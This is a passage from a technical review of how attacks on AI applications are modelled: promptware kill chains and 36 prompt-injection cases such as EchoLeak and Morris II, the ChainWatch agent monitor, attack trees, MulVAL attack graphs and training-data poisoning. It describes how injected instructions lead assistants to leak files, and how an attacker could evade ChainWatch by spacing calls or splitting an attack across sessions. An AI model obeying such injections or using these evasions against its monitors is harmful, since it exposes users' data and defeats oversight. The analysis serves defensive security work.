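Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance third because they use the word for a step that happens inside the victim's application. In the Lockheed Martin chain, a person studies the target before attacking it. A promptware attacker who puts an instruction on a web page may not know which applications will read the page, or what tools those applications have. The attacker can instruct the model to examine its context and choose the next action based on what it finds, but the model can do this only once the instruction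 is in the context.

Most of the attacks don't need this stage, because the attacker already knows the application and writes the later steps in advance. The promptware chain has no stage for the attacker's earlier research into the application, which NVIDIA puts in its first stage. Attacks recorded under the two schemes therefore can't be compared as if "recon" and "reconnaissance" meant the same thing.

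Brodt and colleagues divide persistence into two kinds. An instruction in an email or calendar entry takes effect again only if the application retrieves that item, while one stored in the application's long-term memory affects every later conversation. Persistence is the only optional stage that another stage requires, and only command and control requires it. Command and control needs a persistent instruction that tells the application to keep fetching new ones, and it needs internet access.

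### What the 36 cases show

The cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues call them "prominent" and "popular", but don't explain how they searched for cases, which ones they left out, or who decided whether an attack had reached a stage. The table shows how many stages the attacks reached, with averages calculated from the counts.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
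|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.95 |
| **Total** | **36** | **3** | **11** | **13** | **9** | **3.78** |

No attack reached six or seven stages. The table has 22 cases with four or more stages, but the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one" and its introduction says "at least fifteen", which is the number for the last period alone. Both statements are consistent with the table because they give minimums, but 22 is the figure to use. Narayan and colleagues have repeated 21 as if it were the exact total.

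"Four or more" stages is also easier to reach than it sounds. Every case has initial access and an action on the objective, and all but three also have privilege escalation. The 13 four-stage attacks each have those three stages plus either persistence (nine cases) or lateral movement (four).

The count of persistent attacks depends heavily on how analysts code persistence. In nine of the 17 cases, persistence consists of a message, document or similar item that the application may retrieve again. An analyst could reasonably treat that as part of the delivery, as in NVIDIA's example. That would reduce the number of attacks with four or more stages from 22 to 17, and the number with five from nine to five. The coding may also be inconsistent. An attack on Perplexity's Comet browser and one on GitHub Copilot each entered through a GitHub issue, but Brodt and colleagues count the issue as persistence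 only in the Comet attack and give no rule that explains the difference.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the kill chain. The rise after 2023 is large, but the 2023 figure is based on three cases. The later rise is small, from 7 of 12 attacks (58%) reaching four or more stages in 2024 to 15 of 21 (71%) in the last period. If two more of the 12 attacks in 2024 had reached four stages, that year would have had the higher share.

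The choice of cases could produce a trend by itself. Most are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish something new. Simply stealing data from a chatbot was news in 2023, but by 2025 a researcher probably needed a worm or a poisoned memory to get the same attention. The sample also depends on a few people. Twelve cases come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. Three come from earlier work by Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the paper. All three reach five stages, and one of them is the only case with reconnaissance.

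The cases are still good evidence of what is possible. One successful demonstration is enough to show that, by October 2024, an attacker could poison ChatGPT's memory and control it remotely. It's also plausible that attacks did become longer, because applications gained memory, tools and access to other programs, which give an attacker more to do. But a collection of notable attacks can't show what proportion of all attacks have several stages, or how fast that proportion is growing. Measuring that would require a sample chosen without regard to how interesting the attacks were, such as every confirmed incident at a group of companies over a fixed period.

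### Where the stages fit badly

Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and describe the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". That is reasonable for a defender who uses the stages as a checklist, but the stage counts are still unreliable because merging two stages lowers the count without changing the attack.

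One of Brodt and colleagues' detailed examples is *Invitation Is All You Need*, an attack on Google Assistant in which an instruction in a calendar invitation makes the assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. They count opening Zoom as lateral movement from one application to another and the streaming as the action on the objective, but someone else could easily count the whole sequence as one action.

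The number of stages is also a poor guide to how serious an attack is. In the 2024 ZombAIs demonstration, a web page made Anthropic's computer-use agent run the attacker's code, and ordinary malware then gave the attacker lasting remote control of the computer. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack, because the malware's persistence and remote control happened outside the language model. They count four in EchoLeak, which stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their reason for leaving out conventional malware is consistent, and they note that running code on a computer may start a new kill chain. But a company comparing the two counts could conclude that it should worry more about the data leak than about losing control of the computer.

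Jailbreaking is an awkward match for privilege escalation. In conventional security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions the attacker didn't have, such as an administrator's. A jailbreak doesn't change what the application is permitted to do, so Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities it already has. This definition works well when a model would otherwise refuse, but less well when an agent uses its normal permissions for the wrong person.

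*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates alignment bypass, which gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, from capability abuse, which exploits permissions the agent already has. McHugh classes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse because Copilot already had access to the stolen data. Brodt and colleagues list the automatic mixing of retrieved material as EchoLeak's privilege escalation stage. Without that label, they would count three stages in the attack instead of four.

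Brodt and colleagues have a partial reply. Their definition covers the developer's instructions as well as safety training, so an attack can escalate privileges by overriding an instruction even if the request is harmless. They also say that no escalation is needed when the model would normally carry out the injected request. By that rule, though, at least some cases of capability abuse should have no entry in this column. The difference affects which defence to choose. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may stop an alignment bypass, but it does little against a request to summarise a file and send an email, which is the assistant's job. Removing the assistant's permission to email strangers would work in that case.

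A single line of stages doesn't show branches, a limitation it shares with the path notation for attacks on robots. Morris II, a worm that Nassi and others demonstrated in 2024, spreads between email assistants. An infected assistant drafts an email that contains both private data and a copy of the malicious instruction, so the same email steals data and infects the recipient's assistant. The promptware chain lists lateral movement before actions on objective, which could suggest that the theft depends on the spreading. However, if a filter removed the copied instruction, the worm would stop spreading but the email would still leak the private data.

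An analyst could draw two chains for Morris II, one for the theft and one for the spread. This shows the two results separately but repeats the early stages, so one infected email looks like two attacks. Attack trees and attack graphs can branch, so they avoid this repetition.

These problems limit what defenders can expect from breaking the chain. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay with the same title as the paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain later. This makes sense because prompt injection has no dependable remedy. But among the later stages, only the action on the objective occurs in all 36 cases. Preventing command and control could have interrupted at most two attacks. Preventing persistence could have affected 17, though in some it would only have shortened the theft.

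Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences for each stage and found none aimed at reconnaissance and only three each for command and control and for lateral movement. In the same counts, lateral movement occurred in 11 cases and reconnaissance in one, so the shortage of defences against lateral movement looks more urgent. Brodt and colleagues also concluded that every defence strong enough to prevent a stage, rather than just make it less likely, significantly restricts what users can do with the application. These are judgements from the literature, since the study included no experiments.

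### Recognising the stages automatically

A kill chain would be more useful during an attack if software could recognise the stages as they happened. Wilkens and colleagues built and tested a system that does this for conventional networks. It assigns each security alert a likely stage based on the direction of the traffic. Traffic entering from outside might be reconnaissance or delivery, while an inside computer contacting the outside might be under remote control. The system then links alerts whose stages could follow one another in the kill chain state machine.

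They ran the system on a public dataset of 446,458 alerts, which it reduced to 700 possible attack scenarios. The dataset didn't record which scenarios were real multi-stage attacks, so they counted all 700 as false alarms. They then added a realistic ten-day attack and ran the system again. It correctly linked large parts of the attack and returned 686 scenarios in total, or about 69 a day. This greatly reduces analysts' work, but they still have to find the real attack among the scenarios.

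ChainWatch, which Narayan and colleagues published in July 2026, would apply a similar idea to AI agents. It is a design for a program that sits between an agent and its tools and watches every call and response. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. ChainWatch's kill chain has six stages:

1. Reconnaissance
2. Trust building, in which the attacker makes harmless calls so that the session looks normal
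3. Injection
4. Escalation
5. Lateral movement
6. Exfiltration

ChainWatch would describe each tool call with 20 numbers. Five record the type of action (read, write, execute, use the network or change a configuration), and one rates how sensitive the call's inputs are. Four describe where the data goes, three describe timing, and seven record warning signs in the tool's response, such as text that reads like an instruction.

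A hidden Markov model then estimates the stage. This is a statistical model for a process that moves between states an observer can't see, while producing signs that the observer can. In ChainWatch, the hidden states are the six stages, and the signs are the 20 numbers for each call. The model has three sets of probabilities: π for the stage in which a session starts, A for moving from one stage to another, and B for seeing particular signs in a given stage. For stages s₁ to s_T and observed signs v₁ to v_T, the joint probability is

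P = π(s₁) B(s₁, v₁) × A(s₁, s₂) B(s₂, v₂) × … × A(s_{T−1}, s_T) B(s_T, v_T)

A classifier of this kind usually picks the most probable sequence of stages, so the same call can get different labels depending on what came before it. Suppose the previous stage is known, an agent reads a configuration file, and the signs fit trust building with probability 0.3 and escalation with probability 0.2.

| Previous stage | Score for trust building | Score for escalation | Label |
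|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Trust building |
| Injection | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Escalation |

Five rules then check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. Two would block a call if the agent reads data at a late stage and sends it over the network within five calls, or if it changes a configuration at stage 4 or later, respectively. The remaining three would warn a human reviewer about reconnaissance followed immediately by access to sensitive data, sensitive data moving across several servers, or a jump of two or more stages.

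The rule about jumps conflicts to some extent with the hidden Markov model. Narayan and colleagues want the model to treat jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, so it will tend to label them as moves to a nearer stage. In the example above, the model would label an attacker who went straight from reconnaissance to stealing credentials from a configuration file as building trust, and the rule would not detect a jump. Strong enough warning signs in the call could outweigh this, but nobody has estimated the probabilities that determine how strong they would need to be.

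Narayan and colleagues have no test data because they found no public dataset of sessions that labels the stage of each call. They plan to start with an existing benchmark, MCP-SafetyBench. For now, they have traced five attack scenarios through ChainWatch's design by hand, choosing the features and stages themselves. They report that ChainWatch would raise its most serious alert in all five.

One of those results doesn't follow from their own rules. In that scenario, a WhatsApp tool changes its definition after the user approves it, then redirects the user's messages. Only the rule about jumps applies, and it warns a reviewer without blocking anything. The written traces also mention this rule in only two scenarios, although all five include a jump of at least two stages. Running the rules as code would have exposed these mistakes, which are easy to make by hand.

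The larger gap is that none of the five scenarios is an ordinary session. In the banking scenario, the agent adds a new payee and sends it money. A customer paying a new plumber would produce the same calls, and ChainWatch would block the payment. The model has no state for normal work, so it assigns every call to a stage of an attack. Trust building is the closest fit for harmless calls, but a customer's transfer looks more like exfiltration. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are likely for office tasks that use several servers.

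An attacker could also avoid the rule about reading and sending data by making enough harmless calls between the two steps. Narayan and colleagues assume that attackers won't know the limit of five calls, but a patient attacker might leave a long gap anyway. ChainWatch analyses one session at a time, so it would miss the connections between steps in an attack spread over several sessions.

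## Attack trees and attack graphs: definitions and calculation

Unlike kill chains, attack trees can show alternative ways to reach the same point. Attack graphs can also show one step leading to several results. Analysts can use both to calculate, for example, the cheapest attack or the fewest steps a defender has to block.

### AND, OR and sequential AND

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into sub-goals, which are divided further until they reach actions simple enough to estimate. The name comes from Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), although Mauw and Oostdijk point out in *Foundations of Attack Trees* that similar "fault trees" have a longer history.

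In Schneier's example, the attacker's goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they go under an OR. To overhear the combination, the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so these two steps go under an AND.

Neither AND nor OR records the order of the steps. Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a collection of actions, and they deliberately leave out timing and causes. Several researchers therefore added a sequential AND, or SAND, which requires the sub-goals in a fixed order. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave it a formal definition. In their example, an attacker can take over a file server in two ways:

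OR( SAND(upload a list of trusted computers, use that trust to run commands, gain administrator rights), AND(exploit the login program, exploit its encryption library) )

The three steps in the SAND must happen in that order, while the two in the AND can happen in either order. This affects the total time an analyst calculates. Two three-hour steps take six hours under SAND but could take three under AND if the attacker can do both at once.

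SAND still can't express every pattern of dependency. Jhawar and colleagues build each attack by joining parts in sequence or in parallel. If each step appears only once, this method covers all 19 partial orders on three steps but only 195 of the 219 on four. The 24 missing orders all have the same shape, which the backdoored robot can illustrate. Its malicious action needs both the poisoned model and the trigger, but a fourth step, such as copying the model to a second robot, might need only the poisoned model.

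### A tree for stealing data from an assistant

Suppose an attacker wants private files that a company's AI assistant can read. The attacker can use a hidden instruction or take over an employee's account:

- Obtain the private files (OR)
  - Use a hidden instruction (SAND)
    - Get the instruction to the assistant (OR)
      - A: plant a document that the assistant retrieves
      - B: email an employee whose inbox the assistant reads
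    - C: the assistant follows the instruction
    - D: the assistant emails the files to the attacker
  - Use an employee's account (SAND)
    - E: guess the employee's password
    - F: log in and copy the files

The numbers in the next table are assumed. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and the cost of C is for testing the wording beforehand.

| Step | Cost to the attacker | Probability of success |
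|---|---|---|
| A: plant a document | $200 | 0.5 |
| B: send an email | $50 | 0.4 |
| C: assistant follows the instruction | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| D: assistant emails the files | $0 | 0.8 |
| E: guess a password | $3,000 | 0.1 |
| F: log in and copy | $0 | 0.9 |

Schneier's rule for cost is to take the cheapest option at an OR and add the costs at an AND. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree:

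- Getting the instruction to the assistant costs min(200, 50) = $50.
- Using a hidden instruction costs 50 + 1,000 + 0 = $1,050.
- Using an employee's account costs 3,000 + 0 = $3,000.
- The cheapest attack therefore costs min(1,050, 3,000) = $1,050.

Schneier mentions probability as another possible value but gives no rule for it. The usual rule is to multiply the probabilities at an AND. At an OR, if the attacker tries both options and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*):

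- Getting the instruction to the assistant: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.
- Using a hidden instruction: 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28.
- Using an employee's account: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Obtaining the files: 1 − 0.72 × 0.91 ≈ 0.345.

The two results apply to different attackers. An attacker who spends only $1,050 uses the email route, which works 16% of the time. Reaching a 34.5% chance of success requires trying every route, which could cost as much as $4,250.

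Schneier recommends changing the values to see what a defence would achieve:

| Defence | Cheapest attack | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,050 | 34.5% |
| Reviewers catch every planted document (A fails) | $1,050 | 23.6% |
| The company blocks email to outside addresses (D fails) | $3,000 | 9.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the cost would conclude that reviewing documents achieves nothing, because the cheapest attack never used a document.

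### When two versions of a tree disagree

An analyst can rewrite this tree as a list of complete routes, A–C–D, B–C–D and E–F, under a single OR. Jhawar and colleagues would treat the two trees as equivalent because they describe the same three attacks. The routes cost $1,200, $1,050 and $3,000, so the cheapest attack still costs $1,050. But the probability changes:

1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.388

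The rewritten tree treats C and D as separate attempts on each route, whereas the original counts them only once. The original's 0.345 is correct if an assistant that ignores the instruction in a document would also ignore it in an email, and the rewritten tree's 0.388 is correct if each attempt is independent. An analyst who chooses one tree is therefore making one of these assumptions, possibly without noticing.

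Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this can't happen. The rule for AND has to distribute over the rule for OR, as addition distributes over taking a minimum:

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The probability rule above doesn't have this property, but a rule that uses the probability of the best single route does. It gives 0.20 for both versions of the tree.

One of Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexamples is the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose blocking outside email costs $100, blocking documents that carry hidden instructions costs $300, blocking emails that carry them costs another $300, and nobody can reliably make the assistant ignore such instructions. In the original tree, the cheapest way to stop the hidden instruction is min(300 + 300, 100) = $100. Adding up the costs in the list of routes counts the same $100 block twice, once for A–C–D and once for B–C–D.

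### How an attack tree differs from a taxonomy

A line in a taxonomy means "is a kind of". In an attack tree, which looks similar, a line below an AND means "is needed for", and a line below an OR means "is one way to". Planting a document can appear below data theft in an attack tree because it can be a step towards the theft, even though it is not a kind of data theft.

A child of an OR node is a way to achieve its parent, and sometimes it is also a subtype of the parent. In Schneier's tree for opening a safe, picking the lock is a way to open the safe and, arguably, also a kind of safe-opening. Learning the combination appears beside it in the tree but is only a way to open the safe.

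An attack tree also has only one goal, so where an action appears depends on what the attacker wants. Planting a document could go under "obtain the private files" in one tree and "give employees false bank details" in another. An analyst can still label it with the same ATLAS technique in both trees, so the action keeps its shared name and each tree adds the dependencies.

### State graphs

People usually build attack trees by hand. Schneier suggests passing a tree to colleagues, possibly over several months, and accepts that they may still forget an attack. Attack graphs came from attempts to write programs that find every route.

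In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, and each arrow is an attack step that changes it. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, in *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs*, a 2002 paper, define such a graph as

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ)

where S is the set of states, τ contains the possible moves between them, S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the attacker has succeeded. An attack is a path from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ.

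Sheyner and colleagues generated their graphs with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. They described a network of two target computers and forbade any state in which the attacker controlled the database computer without setting off an alarm. A model checker normally returns one path to a forbidden state, so they modified it to return all of them.

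State graphs grow quickly because *n* independent yes/no conditions allow 2ⁿ states. The small network needed 91 bits, which allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states. (The reprint in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004) misprints 2⁹¹ as "291".) The attacker could reach only 101 of these states, and the program finished in about five seconds. With two more computers, four more kinds of attack step and a more flexible firewall, the attacker could reach 6,190 states and the graph took two hours to build.

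Much of this growth does not help a defender. Suppose ten servers each have one flaw, and an attacker can exploit the flaws in any order. The state graph has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 10! = 3,628,800 routes to control of all ten servers, but the routes differ only in the order of the exploits.

The advantage of a state graph is that it can represent conditions that stop being true, such as "no alarm has sounded". Sheyner and colleagues used this to calculate an attacker's chance of remaining undetected, with assumed detection rates for each step. The best strategy, with a 20% chance, was to break into the other computer first and attack the database from there, because nothing monitored the link between the two. Monitoring that link reduced the chance to 2.5%, whereas monitoring the database computer reduced it only to 16%. The chance for a direct attack on the database computer was also 2.5%,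 which suggests that the calculation let the attacker change route in response to the defence.

### Graphs of conditions and steps

Most of the repetition disappears if each node is a single condition or step instead of the whole system. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 kinds of graph, calls graphs of this type dependency graphs. Some use only conditions as nodes, and others use only steps. Including both makes the logic easier to read, because a step works when all its preconditions hold, and a condition becomes true when any step that produces it works. The ten servers then need only ten steps and the conditions connected to them.

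In the assistant example, steps A and B both lead to the condition "the assistant has read the instruction". Step C then leads to "the assistant is following the attacker's instruction", and step D to "the attacker has the files". The inbox attack adds one step, in which the assistant overwrites the company's bank details. This step starts from the same condition as step D, so the graph can show a single injection leading to two results without repeating the injection.

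### Logical attack graphs and MulVAL

In 2005, Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel introduced MulVAL, a program that builds dependency graphs by logical deduction. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) describes its two inputs. One is a list of facts about the system, such as which programs run on which computers. The other is a set of general rules about what attackers can do, written in the logic language Datalog.

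Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák (2022), in *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs*, describe a rule for guessing the password of an account on a network service, which resembles step E. A simplified version could look like this:

```
controlsAccount(attacker, Person, Service) :-
    canReach(attacker, Host),
    networkService(Host, Service),
    hasAccount(Person, Service),
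    noStrongPasswords(Service),
    noSecondFactor(Service).
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `controlsAccount(…) :-` | The attacker can take over this person's account on this service if all the following are true |
| `canReach(…)` | The attacker can connect to some computer |
| `networkService(…)` | That computer runs the service |
| `hasAccount(…)` | The person has an account on the service |
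| `noStrongPasswords(…)` | The company doesn't require strong passwords for it |
| `noSecondFactor(…)` | The company doesn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone |

The commas mean "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are blanks that the program fills in. Suppose the facts include a reachable mail server running a webmail service, on which Ana has an account with neither protection. The program fills the blanks with the mail server, webmail and Ana, and concludes that the attacker can take over Ana's account. A second rule with the same first line would be another way to reach that conclusion, so alternative rules work like an OR.

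Each use of a rule adds a step to the graph, with arrows from the facts it needs and an arrow to its conclusion. That conclusion can meet a condition in another rule, such as one for logging in and copying files. The rule doesn't include the probability of guessing the password, so the analyst has to supply the 0.1 separately.

### The monotonicity assumption

MulVAL avoids searching every state by assuming that attackers never lose anything they have gained, which is called the monotonicity assumption. Under this assumption, an attacker who takes over a user's account keeps it, whatever happens later.

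The program can then build a single list of the conditions that hold for the attacker. In each round, it checks every step and adds the results of those whose preconditions are on the list. It stops when a round adds nothing. Suppose there are 30 possible steps and 20 conditions that start out false. Every round except the last makes at least one condition true, so there are at most 21 rounds and 21 × 30 = 630 checks. A state graph for the same 20 conditions could have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states.

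Stevanovic and Wachter's test suggests that the reasoning is now quick enough. They used three security scanners to collect facts about 54 web-security exercises and a language model to help write the rules. MulVAL's reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds, out of 24.9 seconds for the whole process.

However, the resulting graphs were often wrong. All 54 exercises produced at least one route to the goal, but only 28 graphs contained every type of flaw that the exercise required. Average coverage was 53.7%, so the other 26 graphs contained only about 4% of the required types on average, and most of them probably contained none. On average, 83.9% of the routes were unrelated to the real flaws. A route means only that the goal follows from the facts and rules, either of which can be wrong.

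The monotonicity assumption causes errors when attackers lose something they had gained. An employee may change a stolen password, or an injected instruction may disappear when the conversation ends. In the attack where an agent deletes both a document and its archived copy, deleting the original looks safe because the archive exists. If "an archive exists" can never become false, the graph will also include a path where the agent deletes the archive first and the original still counts as safe to delete.

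These mistakes mostly overstate the attacker's capabilities, which is safer for a defender than understating them. The exception is a step that depends on something not having happened, such as an alarm sounding. To model such a step, an analyst has to use a state graph or extend the rules.

### Minimal cuts

A cut is a set of steps whose removal blocks every route to the goal. Sheyner and colleagues call such a set "critical". A cut is minimal if every step in it is needed to block all routes, and minimum if no other cut has fewer steps.

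The assistant example has three routes, A–C–D, B–C–D and E–F. To block the hidden instruction, a defender has to remove C, remove D, or remove both A and B. To protect the employee's account, the defender has to remove E or F. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 minimal cuts:

- Minimum cuts, with two steps: {C, E}, {C, F}, {D, E} and {D, F}
- Other minimal cuts, with three steps: {A, B, E} and {A, B, F}

The company can't yet rely on removing C, because there is no dependable way to stop an assistant from following injected instructions. Removing {D, E} looks more practical, since the company could block email to outside addresses and require a second proof of identity at login. But a cut is only guaranteed to stop the attack if every defence in it works perfectly. If some emails still get through, the company has to return to the probability calculation.

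Checking a proposed cut is quick, because a program can delete the steps and test whether the attacker can still reach the goal. Finding a minimum cut is much harder. With 30 steps, there are about a billion possible sets. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* describes the problem as NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Jha, Sheyner and Wing's *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* gives a greedy approximation method with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. In the assistant example, a greedy method could choose C or D first, since each blocks two routes, and then E or F.

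Sheyner and colleagues also give a faster procedure meant to find a minimal cut. It adds steps to a set one at a time until the attacker can no longer reach the goal, but the resulting set may not be minimal. For example, if it chose A, then C, then E, it would stop at {A, C, E}, although C and E are enough. A single pass through the finished set fixes this by removing each step that the remaining ones make unnecessary.

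### Laying a kill chain over a graph

Sadlek and colleagues combined kill chains with attack graphs so that a defender can see which phase each step belongs to. Their Kill Chain Attack Graph is a triple (G, P, f), where G is a directed graph, P is a set of phases taken from ATT&CK's tactics, and f assigns each attack technique one or more of those phases.

G has five kinds of node: the attacker's control over an asset, a property of an asset, a countermeasure, an attack technique and an attack goal. Control has three levels. At level 0 the attacker doesn't know the asset exists, at level 1 they know about it but can't harm it, and at level 2 they can break its security. The countermeasure nodes record defences that the company hasn't applied, such as a strong password policy. These nodes don't change during the attack, so they don't conflict with monotonicity.

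MulVAL builds the attack graph, and a second program adds the phases. Some techniques, such as using a default account, can be part of either Initial Access or Privilege Escalation, so the second program keeps only the phases that fit a partial order, in which Initial Access can't follow Privilege Escalation.

This rule needs care because ATT&CK's columns are not a sequence. In the assistant example, guessing the password would count as Credential Access, and logging in with it could count as Initial Access, which ATT&CK lists earlier. A program that enforced the full column order would reject this attack even though it is possible. The dependencies in the graph are better evidence of the order of steps than the labels are.

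Sadlek and colleagues tested the method on one computer. They wrote the rules and the description of the organisation by hand. The graph began with an employee's address on a public website, continued through a malicious attachment and flaws in Office and Windows, and ended with the attacker destroying or encrypting files. The test shows that the method can reproduce a known type of attack, but not that it finds attacks an analyst would miss.

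Their program also recommends dealing with the techniques and phases that appear in the most attack paths. A defender who simply works down that list can be misled. In the assistant example, C and D each appear in two of the three routes, but removing both still leaves the employee's account open.

### How finely to write the conditions

All these graphs depend on how someone writes the preconditions and postconditions. Varunsegar (2026), in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, examined this in August for 16 ATT&CK techniques. The study ran tests from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that imitate catalogued techniques, on a Windows 11 virtual machine. A language model turned each test and its result into conditions, and a person checked them. Of the 808 conditions, 89 (11%) needed correction. A planning program then looked for a sequence of steps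 that reached a goal.

An earlier system, AURORA, sorts such conditions into nine categories, including File, User and Process. Varunsegar compared these with a simpler set of five, but made the nine-category version by changing only the category names, which the planner ignores. The results therefore had to be identical: the planner found a plan for 13 of the 16 techniques (81.3%) with either set. This doesn't show that five categories are enough.

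For two techniques, AURORA's nine categories separate conditions that the five-category set groups together, but Varunsegar accepts only one of these separations as genuine. Compressing stolen data requires an archiving program and produces a file. The five-category set puts both conditions under Environment, while AURORA's puts the new file under File.

A different test is a better guide to how much detail to include. An account with administrator rights on a computer could not run a command on it over the network until Varunsegar changed one Windows setting, which controls whether such accounts can use those rights remotely. A graph whose only condition is "has administrator rights" would therefore include an attack that fails on any computer with the default setting. Adding another condition fixed this, and the condition fit within the five categories.

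The number of categories therefore matters less than whether each condition distinguishes when a step works from when it fails. For the assistant, "can send email" is too coarse a condition for step D because it would remain true after the company blocked outside addresses. The graph would then still show a leak that the company had already stopped.

Testing techniques one at a time also doesn't show how they depend on one another. Varunsegar's main example is a four-step chain that runs a command, sets a program to start at login, steals credentials from memory and moves to another computer. In the tests, the login step worked without the command, so the planner had no reason to put them in the intended order, and Varunsegar added a dependency by hand. The credential theft failed in all 11 of its tests and got into the chain through a placeholder condition, yet it counts as one of the 13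 successes. Varunsegar concludes that finding the real dependencies would require records of attacks that used several techniques together.

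## Attack graphs built for AI applications

MulVAL's original rules do not cover models or agents, so it needs additional rules to find attacks on AI systems. Researchers have since written such rules for machine-learning systems and for applications that combine several agents. Their published examples are small enough to check by hand.

### Why changing training data is different

MulVAL describes each computer by its software, running services, file permissions and network connections. A graph built from those facts represents an attacker's ability to change any file in much the same way. But changing a file that holds a model's training data can alter the model's decisions, which may affect people and computers far from the one that stores the file. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL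 to record this difference.

The extension links each model to its learning algorithm and training data. It also describes the jobs that turn raw data into training data, so the graph can show corrupted data moving from one computer to another. Other facts record the attacker's access and knowledge. For example, an attacker who can read a model's file gains knowledge of the model, which can be a precondition for another attack.

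One of the poisoning rules has ten preconditions. Among other things, the attacker needs similar data to build a substitute model, permission to write to the training data and its labels, and the ability to query the finished model. The company must also keep retraining the model, because poisoned data has no effect until a model is trained on it.

Bitton and colleagues applied the extension to a hypothetical company network. In this network, a public web server can reach the training data store, and the company retrains its model every hour. The attack graph contains two routes an attacker could take to make the model give wrong answers.

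| Route | Chance of success | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model until an input fools it | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Take over the web server (0.71), break into the data store (0.61) and poison the model (0.35) | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

They conclude that the company should deal with the direct route first. Poisoning would do more damage, but the attacker has to carry out two ordinary break-ins before it becomes possible.

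This ranking is uncertain. The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from a standard system for scoring software flaws, not from observed success rates. The paper's equation for attacks on models also contradicts its example. The equation assigns 0.71 to an attack with low performance, while the example uses 0.35. The example makes more sense, since an attack that performs badly should succeed less often, but an analyst who followed the equation would get a risk of 0.20 for both routes.

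### Agents, channels and missing guardrails

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL again, this time for applications in which several agents pass work to one another. Two of them had also worked on the 2021 extension. An analyst describes the application with facts like these:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | Which agent receives the user's request and which one produces the result |
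| `execCode` | Which tools an agent can use |
| `hacl` | One agent sends data directly to another, through short-term memory, long-term memory or its output |
| `dataFlow` | Two agents exchange data indirectly, through something they share |
| `externalInteraction` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | Which language model an agent uses |
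| `vulExists` | A particular attack works on that model |
| `missingGuardrail` | An agent lacks a protection, such as a filter on its input |

The `vulExists` facts come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues created because no standard catalogue of flaws in language models existed. Each record names an attack, the exact model version it worked on, the matching OWASP and ATLAS categories, and the success rate if the source reports one. In one record, an attack that plants a malicious file among the documents the model retrieves has a 64% success rate against a version of Llama 3.

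The database has 44 records on 37 model versions, so at least 30 of those versions have only one record each. The records come from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. MulVAL treats anything missing from its facts as false, so a model that nobody has tested looks safe. A company could remove an attack from its graph by switching to a model with no record for that attack.

### The trip planner

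The first test application plans holidays. A City Selection agent reads the traveller's request, a Travel Research agent searches online, and an Itinerary Generation agent writes the plan. In the attack, the request contains an added instruction to prefer a certain travel blog. The blog has hidden text that presents a dangerous location as a good restaurant, and the itinerary sends the traveller there.

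MulVAL reaches this result by applying three rules:

| Conclusion | Earlier conclusion it needs | Other facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| City Selection is open to prompt injection | None | It receives the user's request, its model has the relevant flaw, and it doesn't filter its input |
| Travel Research is open to excessive agency | City Selection is open to prompt injection | City Selection sends it data, its model has the relevant flaw, and it can contact the internet |
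| Itinerary Generation is open to misinformation | Travel Research is open to excessive agency | Travel Research sends it data, its model has the relevant flaw, and it produces the final answer |

The chain is simple, and removing any one fact would stop the attack in the graph. The rules include only one guardrail, which filters the traveller's request. If the company instead removed hidden text from web pages, an analyst would have to rewrite the rule for Travel Research before the graph could show the improvement.

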